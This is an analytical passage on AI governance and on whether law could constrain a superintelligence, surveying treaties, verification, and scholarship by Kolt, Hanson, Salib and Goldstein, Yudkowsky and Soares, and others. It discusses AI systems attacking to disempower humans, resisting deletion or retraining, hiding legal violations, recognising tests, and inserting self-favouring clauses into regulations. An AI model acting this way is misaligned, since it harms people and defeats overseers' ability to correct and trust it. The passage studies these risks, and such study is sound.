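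By December 2026, governments had produced several statements about AI risk but no binding limit on AI research. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The companies can therefore decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

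Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework would include the countries missing from Paris, but his appeal doesn't oblige any country to take part. A year is also very short for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union took about six years to negotiate their 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Yet even in that year, AI would make two years' worth of progress at an acceleration factor of two.

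The most important talks are between the United States and China. After their leaders met in September, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November the presidents met again, in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) points out that no written statement included this second agreement. An incident channel can prevent a misunderstanding if, for instance, an American company's runaway agent attacks a Chinese power station, but it does not slow anyone's research.

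Scientific American reports that Anthropic offered the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a loose model for an AI slowdown, and said that a slowdown would need a credible way to show that the laboratories had slowed. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories for thirteen years to check what left the gates. Chips would be harder to monitor than missiles, which are large and have only one purpose, because the same chips can run a hospital's records and train an AI model on the same day.

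Different promises would require different inspections. To verify a limit on the largest training runs, inspectors would have to find the big data centres and measure how the chips were working, which is difficult but resembles earlier arms control. A shared 60-day wait would be much harder to verify. A Chinese inspector in California would have to confirm that a particular model was not helping with capability research, even though the same chips might legally be running it for safety tests. The inspector would need access to the company's most valuable secrets, and the company would reasonably suspect an attempt to steal them. An international agreement might therefore have to set a cruder limit, such as a cap on computing power, than a national law would.

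Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in advance, and RAND's strategy also includes such tools. Some of the work is technical, such as designing chips that can prove how much training they have done without revealing the model. A government can fund this work before deciding whether it wants an agreement, and without trusting its rival. If both governments wait until an explosion frightens them into negotiating, they may agree on a limit but have no way to check compliance.

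## After an explosion: whether law would still matter

Speed limits and treaties bind the people who develop AI. After an intelligence explosion, law would also have to restrain superintelligent systems, or whoever controlled them. The argument that it could not do so has separate steps, and critics dispute different ones, though people often reduce it to the remark that a superintelligence would ignore us.

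### Two reasons to obey

Legal philosophers have two main explanations of why people obey the law: fear of punishment and acceptance of the law. In 1832, John Austin described law as a sovereign's commands backed by threats. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, similarly advised lawyers to view the law as would a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. In the twentieth century, H. L. A. Hart replied that many people also accept the law, using it to judge their own and others' conduct, and would follow it even if nobody were watching.

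In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) applies both explanations to AI. A state could try to punish an AI agent by confiscating its assets, altering it or destroying it. A very capable system might resist, as Yampolskiy and Fox had argued. Kolt adds that the threat of punishment might not deter it, because its motives may differ greatly from those of a person or a company.

The argument that law becomes irrelevant therefore has two premises, that humans cannot coerce a superintelligence and that it does not value their law. If both are true, neither fear nor acceptance gives it a reason to obey. The argument needs both premises. A superintelligence that nobody could punish might still obey the law because it accepted it, just as most diners pay the bill even when they could easily leave without paying. One that did not value the law would still have to obey it if people could switch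 it off.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave a reason to believe the first premise. He thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project so far ahead that it could take control of the world. He called the result a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. Nobody could enforce a judgment against that authority, whether it was an AI or a government that owned one, and courts could stay open only with its permission.

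Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend both premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates their claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity from their claim that it would almost surely want something that did so as a side effect. The latter claim is stronger than the irrelevance argument needs, since a system could ignore human law without killing anyone. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5 often made attacks that, when asked, it recognised as harmful. This offers some support for the second premise but does not show that better training would fail too.

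Yudkowsky still thinks law can be useful now. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that developers use to train and run frontier models. If law can do nothing after superintelligence exists, that is a reason to use it beforehand.

### Law among the machines

The two premises leave out some possible motives. A superintelligence might fear other superintelligences, or it might gain from dealing with people. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yampolskiy and Fox were answering, relied on both motives in *Prefer law to values* (2009).

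Hanson thought people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they are weak or have the right values. Most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, while experts at a workshop were happy to have powerful robots as long as the robots had the right values. Hanson wrote that someone choosing a country to retire to would care about prices, friends and protection from thieves, and would hardly study how the locals answered a survey about their values. He argued that while robots are near human ability, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, he expected people to be like retirees with little work to offer, living on what they own. He thought people could do well if the machines used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as with humans.

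*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post written in reply, explains why powerful machines might keep such a law even if they aren't kind. It treats law as a commitment by a large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade members who hold most of the group's power to change sides together, and each one approached might report the plot. Success would also set a precedent, so those who robbed one minority would have to worry about becoming the next.

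A simple calculation shows how much the precedent could matter. Suppose ten equally powerful AI systems own 99% of the world's wealth and humans own the other 1%. If the AIs seized the human share and divided it equally, each AI's share would rise from 9.9% to 10%. If the seizure also raised an AI's chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, that AI would expect to end up poorer. Now suppose humans own half of everything. Seizing that half would double each AI's share from 5% to 10%, so an AI would expect to gain unless the added risk exceeded 50 percentage points. The calculation ignores the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, but it suggests that this protection is weakest soon after an explosion, when humans still own most things.

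Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks the damage to the economy would strongly deter AI systems from taking humans' property. Forty-nine American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights, take about a trillion dollars' worth of property, and win any civil war that followed. Guive argues that they don't, mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. AI systems with property of their own would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone, even if human labour had become worthless.

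Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in their book's online supplement, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*. They think a single AI may well dominate, leaving no society of machines to keep the peace. Even if such a society existed, its members could respect one another's property and take everything from humans. This need not make them distrust one another, just as people don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from a hen to steal from his neighbours. AI systems might also inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans could do neither, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

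Guive doubts that machines could coordinate so easily, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. That doubt is reasonable for present systems but less reassuring for superintelligent ones, which might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture summary, raises a further problem for Hanson. Law helps people partly because they have poor memories, play favourites and struggle to act together in large numbers, so machines without those weaknesses would have less use for it.

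The objection about the hen depends on a clear boundary between humans and AIs. If AIs could rob humans and everyone understood that the robbery would stop there, the precedent would not frighten any AI. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges this danger and suggests that people would be safer if there were many kinds of AI and many mixtures of human and AI, because these would blur the boundary.

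Speed affects whether such a mixture could develop. Guive expects AI to enter the economy gradually, through organisations that combine people and machines, and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10%. He last edited the essay in January 2026, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. His worst historical case is Tasmania, where Europeans with far better technology suddenly met a small, isolated population and destroyed it. An intelligence explosion would be more like that encounter than like gradual change, so his argument is weakest in the situation that makes people worry about law.

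Hanson's claim that law matters more than values has a separate weakness. Another LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, compares trading with the world economy to having one whose greatest wish was to please you. Hanson can reply that people may not know how to build an AI like that. If they did, though, they would clearly be better off with it.

### Making peace pay

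In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Salib and Goldstein base their argument on what AI could gain from people. They start from the fact that AI systems are property. If a system's goals differ from its owner's, the owner has a reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. A capable system would foresee this and might try to disable humans first. Humans, expecting that, would have more reason to act quickly.

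Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between AIs and humans, in which an attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. The payoffs are illustrative, and each pair lists the AIs' payoff first.

| What happens | Under present law | If AIs can make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
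| Only the humans attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack, though both would prefer peace. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect destruction.

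Salib and Goldstein find a right not to be deleted an unreliable remedy. Suppose that, when only humans act aggressively, such a right raises the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' from 5,000 to 3,500. Humans would then exploit the AIs without destroying them, and the AIs would put up with it because rebellion would bring them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to submit and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. The AIs would also doubt a promise not to delete them, since humans would give something up by keeping it.

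Contracts benefit both sides. An AI might supply a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. It would need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property, but corporations already have similar rights. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce these small sales one at a time, but a treaty in which both sides simply promised not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

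Even then, peace is not guaranteed. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. Salib and Goldstein think law would help by showing what humans intend. If courts had enforced an AI's contracts for years, the AI would have some reason to expect trade to continue.

They leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. It could do more damage than that. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability $h$ that the relationship ends and neither side gains anything more. The expected value of all the trades is then

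$$3 + 3(1-h) + 3(1-h)^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{h}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $h$ is below 0.06%, however long the series continues. With one trade a day, the chance of the relationship ending within a year would have to be below about 20%. An AI that expected a more capable successor to replace it within a year would do better to attack now. More valuable or more frequent trade would give it more reason to keep trading, but rapid progress would tend to shorten the time it could expect the relationship to last.

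AIs far more powerful than humans would also have little reason to share resources peacefully. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AIs were instead 99% sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they would expect about 98% from fighting and would accept peace only if humans kept less than 2%. If they were certain to win without damage, they would have no reason to leave humans anything. If the first candidates for rights can easily overpower humanity, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They therefore limit their argument to AI of "moderate power."

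Salib and Goldstein think AI could become far more capable than people and still gain from trading with them. A lawyer who can earn $1,000 an hour may hire an accountant for $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them faster herself, because her time is worth more. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its own goals. The AI would gain from this only if people didn't consume whatever it was short of. If it were short of energy, keeping people alive would use more energy than their work saved. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict, such as less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. But those groups could hurt one another, so we can learn little from this evidence about a superintelligence.

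Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a right to improve itself, because a sudden gain in its power could change the payoffs and make humans' promises less believable. An intelligence explosion would be such a gain, so their proposal might help keep the peace if AI stayed at moderate power for years, but would probably do little if AI passed through that stage in months. Kolt adds that rights could backfire even without a war, since corporations have used their legal powers to shape law in their own favour.

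### AI that obeys the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues challenge the second premise of the irrelevance argument. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they propose that developers design AI agents to obey human law, even when the person giving the orders wants them to break it. Kolt connects this proposal to Hart's idea of acceptance. An agent that treated the law as its own standard might still obey when nobody could punish it.

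The proposal would also help with a superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI agents replaced them and followed every order, that check would disappear. Law-following agents would preserve it, provided the president could not retrain them.

Kolt reports that researchers can already improve agents' compliance in some tests by telling them to follow the relevant law. But a more capable agent might hide its violations or recognise that it is being tested. An inspector would also have to distinguish an agent that accepts the law from one that obeys only while obedience is useful, and the two would behave alike until the second became powerful enough to stop obeying.

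Ayres and Balkin addressed the problem that some laws are hard to apply to a machine because they depend on a person's state of mind. One solution is to forbid AI agents from doing anything that would be illegal if a person did it. California and New York use similar wording in their frontier-model laws, which cover the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Agents could still exploit loopholes, and billions of them could together cause great harm through decisions that were each lawful.

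Developers have not made obedience to law an absolute requirement. Kolt notes that the "constitution" Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour does not list obedience to law among the model's "hard constraints". Amodei has said that governments could in principle require every developer's constitution to begin with the same section, which would override the rest, and Kolt suggests that this section could be the law. A legislature could pass such a requirement before an explosion, but its effect afterwards would depend on developers finding a way to make the training last through every later generation of models, including those that AI designed.

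### AI as lawmaker, judge and police

An AI that obeys the law may still harm people if it can also change the law. Kolt expects AI agents to take three legal roles. They will be subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or don't. They will use contracts and perhaps courts to pursue their goals. And they will increasingly write, interpret and enforce the law.

AI has already begun to help write legal texts. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI, and some American federal judges have used it to research and write opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the constitution that governs Claude. People still approve these texts. But if an AI drafted financial regulations while other copies of it traded in the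 markets, it could add a clause that favoured itself, and officials might not notice that clause in a thousand pages.

Kolt describes several ways superhuman lawmaking could damage the rule of law. Law could become unstable. If an AI legislature amended the tax code every hour, a taxpayer would face 8,760 versions in a year. Law might also become unintelligible, because a court run by AI could give reasons that no person could follow. And compliance could become impossible. A machine might be able to check a million possible dangers before crossing a road, but no pedestrian could obey a law that required the same. Kolt adds that rules that adjusted to each person in real time would hardly be law at all, since law is supposed to be public and to apply generally.

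People could use AI advisers to keep up with fast-changing law, much as they now use accountants. That would make the law more bearable, and perhaps clearer than a tax code is today. But they would have to trust the adviser, and they could not judge for themselves whether a rule was fair. If the same underlying model drafted the statute, advised the citizen and decided the case, one fault in it could affect all three.

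AI could make law enforcement too effective. Today's police and regulators miss most minor offences, while AI agents might catch nearly all of them. That would be useful against a runaway AI, but Kolt warns that it could also end civil disobedience. In many countries, gay couples lived together illegally for years before legislatures repealed the laws against them. Perfect enforcement would have put many of them in prison and made it harder to argue for repeal. Enforcement by AI agents would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the agents, or to the agents themselves if nobody did.

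### Complete law

Some legal scholars expect AI to make law better. In 2016, Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, predicted a "legal singularity", when abundant data and much better methods of prediction would make legal uncertainty obsolete. A delivery driver, for example, could get a reliable answer at once, without a lawsuit, about whether the law treated her as an employee. Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, quotes Alarie's summary: "The legal singularity contemplates complete law." Alarie took the name from the technological singularity, but as Eliot points out, the legal version would arrive gradually and does not seem to require superintelligence.

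Critics doubt that complete law is possible or desirable. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that law needs people who can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Mireille Hildebrandt, who studies law and computing, warns that predictions based on old judgments can entrench them, when part of a lawyer's job is to persuade a court to decide differently. An intelligence explosion would make it harder to rely on past cases. They are a good guide to whether a driver is an employee, but there would be few or none about a machine invented last week. A superintelligence might fill the gaps by writing new rules, which would raise the question of why people should accept them.

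Alarie describes law becoming more certain, while Kolt describes it becoming less stable and harder to understand. Both expect plenty of law to exist, but it might not protect people. Modern states have detailed law on the sale, transport and slaughter of cattle, and most of it serves the people who own or eat them. AI systems could likewise have contracts, courts and a complete property code, in which the rules about humans mainly cover what to do when they are in the way of construction.

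Writing human rights into that code would not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They expect that the human residents would soon hold the real power despite these laws. The example shows that a right gives little protection when nobody strong enough to enforce it wants to. It assumes that the residents don't want to serve the mice, so it does not rule out a superintelligence that has learned to value human rights.

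People who hope that other machines would enforce human rights face a difficult choice about whether to leave behind separate laws for humans and machines. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against separate laws because they would sharpen the distinction between the two. But Salib and Goldstein would deny AI some rights that people have, including the rights to reproduce and to keep its plans private. Those restrictions are sensible while humans can enforce them. They would also make AI a separate legal class, and that distinction might remain after humans were no longer the stronger side.
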